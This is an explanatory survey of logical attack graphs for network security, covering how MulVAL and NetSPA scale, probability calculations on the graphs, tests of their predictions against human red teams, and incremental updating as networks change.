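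Administrators may also want to know whether the network would survive undiscovered flaws. MulVAL can add invented flaws to programs and repeat the analysis for every combination of flawed programs. With 20 kinds of program, there are 20 ways to choose one flawed program, 190 ways to choose two and 1,140 ways to choose three. On a simulated network of 1,000 machines, checking every combination took 12 seconds for one invented flaw and 273 seconds for two.

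In 2006 Ou and colleagues timed the generation of complete graphs, on a 3.2 GHz Pentium 4 with 1 GB of memory. They again simulated the networks, which had up to 1,000 machines in four arrangements:

- In the fully connected network, every machine could contact every other on all ports.
- The partitioned network had two fully connected halves, with one pair of machines linking them.
- In the ring, each machine could contact only its two neighbours.
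- In the star, all traffic went through one central machine.

The fully connected network was the worst case. Its computing time grew faster than $N^2$ but slower than $N^3$, which Ou and colleagues attributed to the table lookups. Its memory use grew slightly slower than $N^2$. At 1,000 machines, the fully connected and partitioned networks nearly exhausted the computer's memory. In the star network, adding machines did not change the number of derived facts, because the only attack path ran from the attacker through the centre to the target.

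The number of flaws per machine also ranged from 1 to 100 in the simulations. It affected computing time greatly in small networks but less in large ones, where computing time depended mostly on the number of machines. Every simulated machine had the same flaws, each of which let a remote attacker take over a service. Most real networks are less vulnerable, because many of their machines have no such flaw, but they are also less uniform.

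The same paper compares MulVAL with Sheyner's model checker. Sheyner's tool took about 15 minutes to produce its graph of 10 million edges for ten machines. Its running time grew exponentially as machines were added, while MulVAL's times were too short to show a trend on the same chart. Sheyner's tool ran on an older processor with a quarter of the memory, so the comparison isn't quite fair, but a faster computer would only have let it handle a few more machines.

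### Networks with tens of thousands of machines

*Evaluating and Strengthening Enterprise Network Security Using Attack Graphs* (Lippmann, Ingols and colleagues, 2005) describes NetSPA, a tool from a group at MIT Lincoln Laboratory that analyzed larger networks without Datalog. Its graphs show which machines an attacker can take over and through which flaws. The group tested it on three real networks, one at a military site and two at the laboratory, with between 200 and 3,400 computers, and each analysis took a few minutes. Scanners had typically found flaws on hundreds of machines, and NetSPA usually reduced these to fewer than ten that needed checking by hand.

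The group simulated larger networks. A network of 128,000 machines without firewalls, 5% of them open to takeover, took 65 minutes to process. A more realistic network of about 40,000 machines, with a firewall, many subnets and about half the machines open to takeover, took 2 hours and 16 minutes. Ingols, Lippmann and Piwowarski (2006) then introduced a type of graph that grows almost linearly with the size of a typical network, and processed simulated networks of over 50,000 machines in under four minutes.

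Before an attack can be derived, the firewall rules must be analysed to determine which machines can contact which. MulVAL's timings leave this step out because MulVAL takes the result as input, in its host access-control list, whereas NetSPA computes it. The Lincoln work shows that this step can take much longer than generating the graph when firewall rule lists are long. In one simulation, Lippmann and colleagues kept the network at 517 machines and raised the number of address-specific firewall rules from 1 to 2,000. The time to compute the permitted connections rose from 0.7 seconds to about 90 minutes, while the time to generate the graph stayed near a quarter of a second.

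The largest recent MulVAL runs appear to be those in *Finding Software Supply Chain Attack Paths with Logical Attack Graphs*. This extension of MulVAL traces how flawed or malicious software spreads from the machines that build it to the machines that run it, so the input must list the software on every machine. The researchers generated four test networks and ran them on a computer with a laptop processor and 32 GB of memory:

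| Machines | Pieces of software | Statements | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 39,000 | 4 million | 53 seconds |
| 3,000 | 183,000 | 21 million | 13 minutes |
| 6,000 | 186,000 | 40 million | 48 minutes |
| 15,000 | 195,000 | 100 million | 4 hours 46 minutes |

The number of machines alone doesn't predict these times well. The two networks of 3,000 machines differ only in their software, and the one with more software took about 15 times as long. When the input grew by a factor of 4.8, from 21 million to 100 million statements, the time grew by a factor of 22, which is close to the square of the input growth. MulVAL used only one processor thread, so it could be made faster. *Automating Attack Graph Construction for Agentic Pentesting* (2026) still uses MulVAL and XSB for the derivation and adds no new algorithm.

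Several groups have tried to spread the work over many processors. Li and Hale (2025), in *Attack Graph Generation on HPC Clusters*, used a computing cluster at the University of Oklahoma to generate the older kind of graph, in which every node describes the whole network. The graph for a simulated network of 150 computers, a fifth of them vulnerable, had 5.9 million states and 56.6 million edges and took up 13.5 GB. Two cluster computers with 40 threads each generated it in 137 seconds, including 66 seconds exploring states and 69 merging the two partial graphs.

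Using three or four cluster computers made the total time longer, because each additional computer had to send its partial graph to be merged. The benefit was lower memory use, since each computer holds only part of the graph until the merge. Li and Hale note that two earlier "distributed" generators, one with a speed-up of 2.65, had been tested only on single computers. For an organisation with thousands of machines, the type of graph matters more than the number of processors, since the logical graphs covered 15,000 machines on one ordinary computer.

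Timings from different groups are hard to compare because each group builds its own test networks. *Behind the scenes of attack graphs* (Palma and Bonomi, 2025) provides a generator of vulnerable networks so that researchers can test their algorithms on similar data.

### Why paths multiply in a small graph

Suppose a network has ten zones in a row with two machines in each, and an attacker on either machine in a zone can break into both machines in the next. The network has 20 machines and only 38 possible break-ins, 2 into the first zone and 4 between each pair of neighbouring zones. But the attacker has two choices in every zone, so there are $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ paths to the last zone. Each additional zone adds 4 break-ins to the graph and doubles the number of paths.

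There are far more paths without zones. If an outside attacker and 20 machines can all reach each other, there are about $3.3 \times 10^{17}$ paths to any given machine, even if the attacker never takes over the same machine twice. This is why MulVAL's first version, which printed the paths one by one, failed on a real network of 20 machines. The complete graph avoids the problem because paths share nodes, but any analysis that lists the paths will have the same problem.

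Palma and Angelini (2023) report in *It Is Time To Steer* that the largest network for which they could list every path in a reasonable time, meaning hundreds of hours, had 20 machines with 50 flaws each. They conclude that attack graphs scale poorly, while Ou and colleagues conclude that theirs scale well. Both are right about what they measured, but they measured different things. Palma and Angelini take generating an attack graph to mean listing all its paths, whereas Ou and colleagues stop once they have the nodes and edges.

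Many questions don't require a list of paths. To find out whether a patch protects a server, an analyst can remove the flaw from the input and run the derivation again. An analyst needs whole paths to give each one a risk score, or to model a contest in which the attacker picks a path and the defender picks a place to guard. *Offensive Robot Cybersecurity* (2025) analyses a contest of this kind and suggests using just enough paths to cover every edge. In the network with ten zones, 4 of the 1,024 paths are enough, since there are 4 possible break-ins between neighbouring zones. These paths include every known attack step but not every combination of steps, so the defender may overlook the combination that is easiest for the attacker.

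*Towards Efficient Attack Tree Generation from Attack Graphs for Unobservable Target Analysis* (2026) first reduces the graph to the parts relevant to one target, but notes that the number of paths in the remaining graph may still grow exponentially.

Palma and Angelini propose sampling attack paths instead of listing them all. Their program walks at random through the network, collects the paths it finds and estimates how risk is distributed over all paths. They checked the estimates on networks small enough to list every path. The sampled distribution was off by up to 20 percentage points after 9% of the full run, and it took 68% of the run to get within 5 points.

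Sampling works better when the program steers it toward the attacks an analyst asks for, such as unlikely but very damaging ones. The program learns which flaws tend to occur on such paths and looks for more of them. Steered sampling found over 95% of the matching paths after 11% of the run, compared with about 20% for unsteered sampling. However, 11% of an exponentially growing number still grows exponentially, and nobody can check the share found when a network has too many paths to list. A sample can also miss a rare path that an intruder will use.

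### Grouping machines

Many machines in a company are nearly identical, so an analyst can treat a group of them as one. Ou and colleagues suggested in 2005 that a network of 12,000 machines might contain only a dozen kinds. With one representative for each kind, the number of pairs of machines falls from 144 million to 144. Grouping is safe only if the machines have the same software and the same position behind the firewalls, and the team did not establish exactly when it gives correct results.

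NetSPA can group machines automatically. It starts with large groups and splits one when it finds that an attacker could take over some of its members but not others. Lippmann and colleagues tested this on a simulated network of about 1,000 machines, in which six machines exposed to the internet each led to six more behind the firewall. Grouping cut the graph from 18,403 nodes to 5, and the time to generate and analyse it from 88 seconds to about a tenth of a second. The ungrouped graph was so large because it repeated everything deeper in the network for each of the 36 combinations.

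The grouped graph does not show which member of a group makes the next step possible. If two web servers form a group and only one is allowed to contact the database, the graph shows only that the group can reach the database. An administrator can see that patching both servers would stop the attack, but not that patching one would be enough. *Improving Attack Graph-based Self-Protecting Systems* (2025) combines this kind of grouping with filtering, and measures how much accuracy the risk estimates lose when the computation is made faster.

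### Ranking fixes

A graph that takes only seconds to generate may still be too large for a person to read. NetSPA therefore ranks possible fixes. An administrator can assign a value to each machine, and the program calculates what percentage of the total value an attacker can capture. It then recalculates this percentage as if the exploitable flaws were removed from one machine at a time, and records how far it falls. It also tests some groups of machines together, because patching one of two exposed servers achieves little if the attacker can get in through the other.

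Ranking the fixes can take longer than generating the graph. For the simulated network of about 40,000 machines, generation took 27 minutes and ranking took 81. Lippmann and colleagues acknowledge that NetSPA compares every fix with the original network, so the second fix on the list isn't necessarily the best one to make after the first. To find the best second fix, an administrator would have to apply the first, compute the graph again and take the new top recommendation.

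### Probabilities on the graph

Analysts can also rank attacks by how likely they are to succeed. A Bayesian attack graph is an attack graph with probabilities, which an analyst assigns to the input facts and carries forward to the goal. If all the events are independent, the rules for this are simple. A rule application needs all its conditions, so its probability is their product. A derived fact needs only one of the rule applications that lead to it, so if these have probabilities $q_1, \dots, q_k$, the fact has probability

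$$1 - (1-q_1)(1-q_2)\cdots(1-q_k).$$

Attack steps often share a cause, which complicates the probability calculation. In the web server example, the attacker can write to the file server through `mountd` or NFS Shell, and both routes start from the web server. Suppose the attacker takes over the web server with probability 0.5, and each route then works independently with probability 0.8. At least one route then works with probability $1 - 0.2 \times 0.2 = 0.96$, so the attacker reaches the files with probability $0.5 \times 0.96 = 0.48$.

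The simple rules give a different answer: each route has probability $0.5 \times 0.8 = 0.4$, and the two together have probability $1 - 0.6 \times 0.6 = 0.64$. This is too high, because the attacker must go through the web server to reach the files, and the probability of breaking into it is only 0.5. The calculation counts the single break-in at the web server as two independent chances.

The error also distorts estimates of how much a fix helps. If an administrator closes one of the routes, the true probability falls from 0.48 to 0.40. Under the simple rules it appears to fall from 0.64 to 0.40, so the fix looks three times as useful as it is. Matthews and colleagues found a smaller discrepancy on a small part of their example network, where the simple rules gave 0.7795 and the correct value was 0.7104.

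Cycles cause a separate problem, because standard methods for Bayesian networks don't allow them. Suppose an attacker can take over machine A directly with probability 0.5, and an attack from A on machine B, or from B on A, works with probability 0.8. The attacker can reach B only through A, so B doesn't provide another way to get into A for the first time, and the correct probability for A is 0.5. But if a program keeps applying the simple rules around the cycle, the figure for A climbs to about 0.74. The calculation Matthews and colleagues use ignores such circular contributions and gives 0.5.

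Exact methods handle shared causes correctly, but they quickly become slow. Matthews and colleagues found that variable elimination, an exact method, took about as long on a graph of 24 nodes as their own approximate method took on one of 11,500. The approximate method took up to about 155 minutes for 15,000 nodes, which they equate to at least 750 machines with five flaws each. MulVAL's derivation has handled far larger networks, so an organisation may generate a graph that is too big for this kind of probability analysis. Matthews and colleagues also mention an exact method that other researchers made practical by dividing the network into clusters.

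Matthews and colleagues measured an average error of about 0.011 for the approximate method, but they could measure it only on graphs without cycles and with at most 26 nodes. This error is small compared with the uncertainty in the inputs. They set the probability of exploiting a flaw at 0.71 if the attack has low complexity and 0.35 if it has high complexity, so three low-complexity attacks in a row are about as likely to succeed as one high-complexity attack. These values are weights from the scoring formula of the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, an industry standard for rating flaws, and were not derived from how often attackers succeed.

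## Testing the predictions against real attacks

An attack graph is a set of predictions about which attacks can succeed, and an organisation can check them by having people attack the network. Researchers have rarely done this. In *An empirical test of the accuracy of an attack graph analysis tool*, Sommestad and Sandström (2015) compared MulVAL's predictions with what two professional teams achieved in two days. As far as they knew, this was the first test of an attack-graph tool against observed attacks. The teams took over 29% of the machines that MulVAL had classed as impossible to take over, but only 8% of those it had classed as possible.

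### What counts as a wrong prediction

A false positive is an attack that the graph predicts is possible but that fails when tested. A false negative is an attack that succeeds even though the graph marks it as impossible. False negatives are usually worse because the defender believes a route is closed and stops worrying about it.

To count either kind of error, a tester must decide whether to compare single exploits, whole attack paths or machines. Sommestad and Sandström mainly compared machines. For each one, they checked whether MulVAL predicted that an outsider could run code there with full control, and whether anyone did. By this measure, a tool can be right about a machine even if it is wrong about how the attacker gets in.

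The meaning of "possible" is also open to dispute. Under the possibilistic reading, as Sommestad and Sandström call it, an attack is possible if it has any chance of success. Under a probabilistic reading, the attacks in the graph should be likely to succeed. Suppose an attack works once in a hundred attempts, and a team tries it once and fails. Including that attack in the graph is correct under the possibilistic reading but wrong under the probabilistic one. If an attack succeeds that the graph shows as impossible, the graph is wrong under both readings.

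Sommestad and Sandström found it unclear which of the two interpretations attack-graph developers intend. They therefore required that, under either one, attackers succeed more often where the tool predicts success than where it doesn't, and that the graph include every successful attack.

### The exercise of November 2012

The researchers set up more than a thousand virtual machines (simulated computers that run real software) and used 199 of them as targets, divided among eight fictitious organisations. Some organisations had only a few computers, while others had several subnetworks separated by firewalls. The machines ran many versions of Windows and Linux with ordinary office and server software. They were more vulnerable than a typical company's machines, and some had not been updated for a decade.

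Scripts simulated office workers by sending emails, visiting websites and opening files in patterns taken from the records of 17 real computer users. Unlike most real employees, the simulated workers clicked every link and opened every attachment they received, so the researchers marked them as `incompetent` in MulVAL's input.

One team consisted of researchers from the Swedish Defence Research Agency, and the other of security specialists from the Swedish armed forces. They had to find secret keys hidden on some of the machines, using only public tools and known exploits. They worked from noon on a Tuesday to noon that Thursday, logged 134 attempts to break in, and gained full control of 40 machines.

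MulVAL had better information about these networks than most companies could supply. The researchers took the users and accounts from the files with which they had built the networks, and the permitted connections from the actual firewall settings. Nexpose, a commercial scanner, supplied the flaws, and the researchers repeated its scans under controlled conditions to make the results reliable. In the resulting graphs they found 495,360 attack paths. The predictions compare with the outcomes as follows:

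| MulVAL's prediction | Taken over | Not taken over | Total | Share taken over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Possible | 6 | 74 | 80 | 7.5% |
| Impossible | 34 | 85 | 119 | 28.6% |
| All machines | 40 | 159 | 199 | 20.1% |

The teams were 3.8 times as likely to take over a machine that MulVAL had classed as "impossible" as one it had classed as "possible". MulVAL predicted only 6 of the 40 successes, or 15%. It had classed 80 machines as possible, and a random selection of 80 would have included about 16 of the successes. It also classed as possible 74 of the 159 machines that the teams did not take over, or 47%. Overall, MulVAL was right about 91 of the 199 machines, or 46%, but that share isn't very informative because classing every machine as impossible would have been correct for about 80% of them.

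A single Windows flaw, CVE-2008-4250, may explain much of the reversal. The teams used it to take over 24 machines, but Nexpose had not reported it. MulVAL can't derive a path through a flaw that is missing from its input, so all 24 were presumably in the "impossible" group. Without them, the teams took over 10 of the other 95 "impossible" machines, or 11%, compared with 8% of the "possible" ones. On these figures, MulVAL's predictions look uninformative rather than backwards. The 24 machines also aren't 24 independent mistakes, and other errors may repeat in the same way because the researchers built the 199 machines from only 88 templates.

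### Why MulVAL missed successful attacks

In all 34 false negatives, the teams got into the machine through a flaw that the scanner, Nexpose, had not reported. Such gaps are normal. Sommestad and Sandström cite an earlier test in which scanners detected only about half of the flaws in a network. Missed flaws affect an attack graph more than a list of flaws, because the graph misses a path if any flaw on that path is missing. If a scanner detects each flaw with probability one half, independently of the others, it will detect all the flaws on a three-flaw path only one time in eight.

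The researchers then added the missed flaws to the input by hand and repeated the analysis. MulVAL now predicted 13 of the 40 successes instead of 6. For the other 27 machines, it predicted that an attacker could run code but not gain full control.

In the 2012 test, MulVAL assigned too little privilege to remote exploits. After each one, it gave the attacker only a vague level of access, called `someUser`, whereas the 2005 design gave the attacker the rights of the attacked program. Only local exploits led to full control in the test. Yet each of the seven flaws that Nexpose missed can give an attacker full control directly. For six of them, the National Vulnerability Database listed a full impact on confidentiality, integrity and availability, which suggests full control.

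The number of successes that MulVAL predicted therefore depended on the input and on how much access counted as a compromise:

| Input | Access that counts | Successes predicted, out of 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Original scans | Full control | 6 |
| Missed flaws added | Full control | 13 |
| Missed flaws added, with full control as their effect | Full control | 40 |
| Missed flaws added | Any ability to run code | 40 |

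The study is inconsistent about the third row. Its results section gives all 40 machines, but its conclusion says all but one.

The reading in the last row is the most generous to MulVAL because it accepts any level of access. It leaves no false negatives, but MulVAL then also flags the vast majority of the machines that nobody took over. A tool that flagged all 199 machines would also predict every success, but it wouldn't help an administrator decide where to start. Sommestad and Sandström don't report how many false positives come with the correction in the third row. If an analyst assumed full control for every remote flaw, not just the missed ones, MulVAL would probably flag most of the same machines as in the last row.

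Both corrections also rely on hindsight. The researchers knew which flaws to add because the teams had just used them, but a security team preparing for an attack would have to find them another way. The score of 40 out of 40 helps locate the errors, but it doesn't predict how MulVAL would do with a better scanner.

Even the 13 correct predictions had the wrong paths. In each, MulVAL predicted that the attacker would gain full control through an additional step, either a local exploit or the reuse of a root account captured elsewhere, but the teams gained it directly. An administrator who relied on the predicted path might patch the local flaw to keep an intruder from gaining full control, but the patch would not help if the remote flaw gives full control by itself.

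### What failed attacks can show

The 34 false negatives are solid evidence, because a single success refutes a prediction that an attack is impossible. The 74 false positives are weaker evidence. Sommestad and Sandström acknowledge that an attack the teams did not achieve in two days may still be possible, and that some of the 74 might have been correct in another test.

The 74 also include machines that the teams scanned without finding an attack worth trying. When the teams attacked, they typically guessed passwords, sent malware by email or targeted web applications, and they rarely tried a reliable exploit from one of MulVAL's paths. Many of these predictions therefore went untested, and the 8% is a lower limit on the share of "possible" machines that an attacker could have taken over.

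Sommestad and Sandström argue that the 34 false negatives remain even on the possibilistic reading, on which failed attacks don't count against the graph. They add that MulVAL doesn't consistently assume the worst case. A remote exploit can give an attacker full control, so a tool meant to include every conceivable attack should have derived full control, not `someUser`. Some of its other rules overestimate the attacker, so MulVAL's output isn't reliable as either a worst case or an estimate of what is likely.

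Another objection is that the exercise tested the Nexpose scanner rather than MulVAL. Sommestad and Sandström partly accept this, but point out that MulVAL still missed 27 of the 40 successes after they added the flaws. They also argue that the scanner belongs in the test because researchers promote attack graphs as a method that runs automatically on scanner output. The earlier test of scanners gives no reason to expect Nessus, which MulVAL's developers support, to have been significantly more accurate.

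The teams were also not typical intruders, since they included no malware writers or disgruntled employees, for instance. But they used public exploits against known flaws, which is what MulVAL models, so if anything this should have made its predictions more accurate. Sommestad and Sandström similarly argue that the tool should have had accurate information about the outdated machines because their flaws were well known. That argument is less convincing, because Nexpose missed a Windows flaw that had been in the catalogue for about four years.

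The teams also chose their targets instead of attacking at random. Random attacks might have included many hopeless ones that MulVAL could easily have ruled out, which would have improved its score. But real intruders don't attack at random either, and the choice of targets doesn't explain why the teams did better where MulVAL found no way in. Errors in the teams' logs are also an unlikely explanation, because screen recordings for half of the attackers matched the logs except for some failed attempts that the attackers hadn't written down.

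The test covered only one exercise, with one scanner and one attack-graph tool. Sommestad and Sandström advise interpreting the results with caution and recommend more tests. They expect similar tools, including NetSPA, to have the same weaknesses because they need the same kind of input, but they did not test any of them. They also did not test whether ranking the paths would have made the output more useful.

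### Repeating a single attack

Testers can better estimate how likely an attack is to succeed, beyond whether it is possible, by repeating it many times on a copy of a machine. In *HAVE*, Sammartino and Pasquini (2026) wrote small programs with known kinds of flaw and compiled them with three levels of built-in protection. The attack on one flaw, which lets an attacker corrupt the program's memory, succeeded in all 100 attempts with no protection, 20 of 100 with partial protection and none of 100 with full protection.

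A scanner still rated the fully protected program critical. In a network model based on such ratings, the attack would have had a 0.85 chance of success. Attacks on a second program, which had a flaw that lets an attacker insert commands, succeeded in every attempt at every level of protection, because these protections guard only memory. The scanner gave both programs the same rating, so an attack graph that relied on it could not distinguish an attack that almost always failed from one that always succeeded.

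Sammartino and Pasquini fed their measurements into a simulated network of five nodes. The estimated probability that an attacker reaches the target fell by 38% in the scenario where the ratings had overstated the danger, and rose by 132% in the scenario where they had understated it. These figures show how sensitive the estimates are, but they don't show that the new estimates are right, because Sammartino and Pasquini tested only individual attacks and not an intrusion through a whole network.

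An attack may still be possible even if 100 out of 100 attempts fail, because the 95% confidence interval for its success rate extends to 3.7%. The trials also test only the exploits that the researchers wrote, and someone with a better exploit might succeed. Sammartino and Pasquini therefore treat a measured success rate as a lower limit on how exploitable the flaw is.

### Other tests in the field

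Few other field tests have measured the accuracy of attack graphs, although MulVAL is well studied. *A Survey of MulVAL Extensions and Their Attack Scenarios Coverage* counted 938 academic publications that mention the tool and 38 that extend it. Sommestad and Sandström looked for earlier accuracy tests under realistic conditions and found none for MulVAL or its main rivals.

The closest thing found to a test against real attacks is a 2011 paper, *An empirical study of a vulnerability metric aggregation method*. Zhang, Ou and colleagues ran MulVAL on seven Windows servers in daily use at Kansas State University and calculated how likely an attacker was to take over each one. They checked the results against scan reports and the system administrator's judgement, but nobody attacked the servers.

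The check still exposed errors in the model. One server had 67 flaws in four applications, and another had 4 flaws in two. The model calculated probabilities of 0.99 and 0.89, which seemed too close together. The administrator explained that ten flaws in one application are less dangerous than one flaw in each of ten applications, because an attacker who doesn't know an application well will probably fail against all of its flaws. The researchers then grouped the flaws by application, and the probabilities became 0.98 and 0.73.

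Zhang and colleagues noticed a similar problem with multi-step attacks. An attacker who has just succeeded on one machine will almost certainly succeed on the next with the same exploit. If the exploit works with probability 0.6, the probability that it works on both machines is therefore close to 0.6, rather than the 0.36 given by multiplying the two probabilities.

The researchers thought even the corrected figures looked too high. Most of the flaws required someone to open a file or web page on the server, which rarely happens on such machines, yet the model used a probability of 0.8. An administrator who knows the machines can catch mistakes like these, but an administrator's agreement with the figures is not evidence that real attackers would succeed at the calculated rate.

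Other researchers have used real attacks for different purposes. *Empirical Analysis of System-Level Vulnerability Metrics through Actual Attacks* (Holm, Ekstedt and Andersson, 2012) tested severity scores rather than attack graphs against data from a cyber defence exercise. Malzahn, Birnbaum and Wright-Hamor (2020), in *Automated Vulnerability Testing via Executable Attack Graphs*, present a tool that generates an attack graph and automatically launches the attacks on its paths. They ran it in a virtual environment to show that it is practical and usable.

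*The MAL Simulator* (2026), which describes software for simulating attacks on attack graphs, explains why accuracy is difficult to test. To compare a simulation with a real test network, researchers need an attacker that behaves the same way in both. The team had an automated attacker for its test network but did not evaluate the simulator's predictions because the attacker's behaviour was hard to reproduce in the simulator.

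A 2025 defence exercise in Singapore provides indirect evidence about false negatives. *AEGIS* (Tung, Shi and colleagues, 2026) analyses the attack scenarios for the exercise's network of 46 machines. In one scenario, written by human experts, the attackers took over 28 machines without using any catalogued flaws. They exploited the design of Active Directory, Microsoft's system for managing accounts and permissions. In another, they took over 11 machines using 2 exploits for catalogued flaws and 14 other techniques.

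An attack graph built only from scanner-reported flaws would miss the takeover of those 28 machines. It can include such techniques if someone writes rules for them, as the Princeton team did for the NFS file-sharing system. Tung and colleagues did not run MulVAL on the network, so the exercise provides no error rate for its predictions.

During their preparations, they also found open ports, default passwords and loose firewall rules that the designers had not intended. A description based on the design would therefore have been wrong, even for a purpose-built network. Sommestad and Sandström avoided most such errors by taking their facts from validated configuration files, but an ordinary company may not be able to do this.

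### Graphs from rules that language models drafted

Scanners and rules were still the main sources of error in a more recent evaluation. Stevanovic and Wachter built a pipeline that produces MulVAL graphs for websites (*Automating Attack Graph Construction for Agentic Pentesting*, 2026). They want to give these graphs to AI agents that test systems for weaknesses, but they evaluated only the graphs.

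The pipeline gets its input from three scanners. Trivy looks for known flaws in installed software and for unsafe settings, Semgrep searches source code for risky patterns, and Nmap identifies open ports and the services behind them. A program merges their findings and translates them into Datalog facts.

Two language models, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-4o, drafted the interaction rules in advance. MulVAL derives the graph from these rules without using a language model. The rules have an upper layer that describes general techniques from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of what attackers do, and a lower layer that covers common types of web flaw. Connecting rules link the two layers, so a scanner's finding about a login form, for example, can support a conclusion about gaining access to the server. People inspected the rules relevant to websites, but the pipeline doesn't automatically check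 whether rules are correct.

Stevanovic and Wachter tested the pipeline on 54 web-security exercises from security competitions. Each exercise is a deliberately vulnerable website where the solver has to find a hidden piece of text. The researchers used the source code and published solutions to determine which types of flaw a solver needs, then looked for those types in the attack paths.

| Measure | Result |
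|---|---|
| Exercises with at least one path to a compromise (goal reachability) | 100% |
| Average share of the required flaw types that appear in the paths (vulnerability coverage) | 53.7% |
| Exercises in which all required types appear | 51.9% (28 of 54) |
| Exercises in which no required type appears | 44.4% (24 of 54) |
| Average share of paths that contain no required type (noise-path rate) | 83.9% |

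The 100% score for goal reachability is less impressive than it looks, because every website in the test can be compromised and a program that always predicted a compromise would also score 100%. In 24 exercises, MulVAL predicted a compromise although none of its paths contained a flaw type from the known solution, so, as in the Swedish exercise, a correct prediction about the target can rest on the wrong path.

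The graphs almost always covered either all or none of the flaw types an exercise required, because 50 of the exercises require only one type. Four exercises require two types, and the graphs covered both types in one of these, one type in two and neither in the fourth. The graphs most often missed cross-site scripting, a flaw that lets an attacker use a website to run code in another visitor's browser. They missed it in six exercises.

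The 24 exercises without coverage also raise the noise-path rate, because all paths in an exercise count as noise if none contains a required type of flaw. For the average over all 54 exercises to be 83.9%, the average over the other 30 must be about 71%. So even when the graph includes part of the solution, most of its paths are noise on average.

A noise path isn't necessarily a false positive, because the researchers compared the paths with one known solution and didn't carry out the attacks. If a website has a second flaw that its designers overlooked, a path through it could work and still count as noise. In a company's network, a defender would want to know about such a path. Stevanovic and Wachter therefore warn against tailoring the rules to the known solutions, which could keep an agent from finding other attacks that work.

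The measure can also undercount false positives. A path counts as relevant if it contains the right type of flaw, but it may place the flaw on the wrong page or depend on a condition that doesn't hold. An attack along that path would fail, so the path is a false positive even though it isn't counted as noise. The true share of false positives could therefore be higher or lower than 83.9%, and measuring it would require attempting the attacks.

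Stevanovic and Wachter list several possible reasons for the errors. A scanner may overlook a flaw, the translation may drop or mislabel a finding, or the rules may lack the right type of attack or allow irrelevant ones. They did not measure how much each contributes. Sommestad and Sandström did so in part, by correcting the scans and the privileges separately. Stevanovic and Wachter also haven't yet tested whether the graphs help an AI agent, but they propose comparing agents that get a graph with agents that get only the scanners' findings and agents that get neither.

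## Keeping the graph current as the network changes

An attack graph describes a network as it was when someone collected the input facts. Afterwards, administrators patch programs, add machines and edit firewall rules, and attackers adopt new techniques. A graph that was accurate at first can therefore later omit flaws and rely on crude attack rules, the problems that spoiled MulVAL's predictions in the Swedish exercise.

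Most of these changes affect only the facts. A patch removes the fact that a machine has a flaw, a new machine adds facts about its services and connections, and a firewall edit adds or removes permitted connections. A newly published flaw also usually needs only new facts, because MulVAL's original rules describe general kinds of attack. Software can collect these facts and repeat the derivation.

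Developers have to write new rules for new kinds of attack or technology. Ou and colleagues give the example of `sudo`, a Unix program that lets permitted users run commands under another account. A mistake in its settings file could let every user act as one particular person. To include this in the graph, developers would have to write a rule for what `sudo` does and extend the scanner to read the file. The team expected to need such rules for only a few programs, so the set of rules would grow much more slowly than the list of known flaws.

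### Collecting the facts

In 2005, collecting the facts took much longer than reasoning about them. Scanning one machine took 236 seconds, while a derivation over 2,000 machines took 15.8 seconds. The scanner ran on a much slower computer, which exaggerates the difference, but it also covered only one machine.

Ou and colleagues also tried scanning many machines at once on PlanetLab, a worldwide testbed of over 500 Linux computers. They chose 47 machines in North America, Europe and Asia, logged in to 39 and installed the scanner on 33. The first machine returned its results after just over a minute, and 25 had done so within 10 minutes. When the team stopped the test at 15 minutes, four machines had still not returned results. The team expected faster and more even responses on a local network, but a company with offices in several countries may have similar delays.

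They therefore recommended that each machine scan itself at regular intervals or whenever its configuration changes. The analysis can rerun whenever a report arrives. One drawback is that the facts come from different times. If a server is patched on Monday and a firewall opens a connection to it on Tuesday, a graph that combines last week's scan with Tuesday's connections contains an attack path that never existed.

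New advisories also required every machine to be scanned again, because the 2005 scanner read a machine's configuration and compared it with known flaws in one operation. The team wanted to separate the two tasks so that a program could check new flaw definitions against stored configurations.

The list of permitted connections is even harder to keep up to date by hand. Many networks assign addresses automatically, so an address in a firewall rule may belong to a different machine tomorrow. Access can also depend on whether a user has logged in to a central server, so the permitted connections can change during the day without anyone editing a rule. In a network of 2,000 machines without internal firewalls, adding one machine creates up to 4,000 new connections, one to and one from each existing machine.

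This is easier in a software-defined network, where a central program controls the switches and so already has the information about which machines can contact which others. Older networks still need an external scanner to discover their connections, but *FASHION* (Callahan, Curry and colleagues, 2020) notes that a software-defined network does not.

### Recomputing only what changed

Once the new facts are available, the simplest approach is to repeat the whole derivation. This takes seconds for a few thousand machines with ordinary input, so it would be enough for many organisations. It is less practical when an administrator wants to try out many changes, or when the input is as large as in the software supply-chain tests, where the largest run took almost five hours.

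Saha (2008), in *Extending Logical Attack Graphs for Efficient Vulnerability Analysis*, described a version of MulVAL that updates only the affected parts. MulVAL's engine, XSB, already keeps a table of questions and answers. Saha, then at Motorola in India, modified it to store three more things:

- For each derived fact, the engine stores every rule application that leads to it, which Saha calls a support, and the facts that each support uses.
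- For each question, it stores which other questions depend on the answers.
- For each derived fact, it stores the length of the first derivation it found. Input facts have length 0, and a support is one step longer than the longest of its conditions.

When someone adds a fact, the engine first marks the questions that might gain answers. It then evaluates them in order of dependence, looking only for combinations of facts that include a new one. Suppose an administrator opens a connection from the web server to a database. For the multi-hop rule, the engine only has to check whether the attacker can run code on the web server. If so, the attacker can now send traffic to the database, and the engine applies this new fact to other rules in the same way.

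For a rule with conditions $r_1, \dots, r_n$, let $r_i$ also stand for the old facts that match condition $i$, and $\delta r_i$ for the new ones. The engine evaluates $n$ versions of the rule, and version $i$ uses

$$(r_1 \cup \delta r_1), \dots, (r_{i-1} \cup \delta r_{i-1}),\ \delta r_i,\ r_{i+1}, \dots, r_n.$$

Condition $i$ is therefore the last to use a new fact, so every combination with at least one new fact appears in exactly one version. Combinations of only old facts never appear.

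The engine can also stop early. Suppose an administrator records that some documents are in a folder on the file server. This might give the attacker access to more data, which might violate the policy, so the engine marks both questions for rechecking. If it finds that the attacker can't open the folder, it doesn't need to recheck the policy.

Deletion needs more care, because a fact that follows from the deleted one may also follow from something else. In the web server example, repairing `mountd` removes one way to gain write access to the shared folder, but NFS Shell still provides another. An engine that deleted every fact that followed from the `mountd` flaw would wrongly mark the workstation as safe.

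Keeping every fact that still has some support would also be wrong. Suppose the administrator disconnects the shared folder from the workstation, so the attacker can no longer change the workstation's programs. In the stored graph, root rights and the ability to change programs would still support each other, so both facts would stay.

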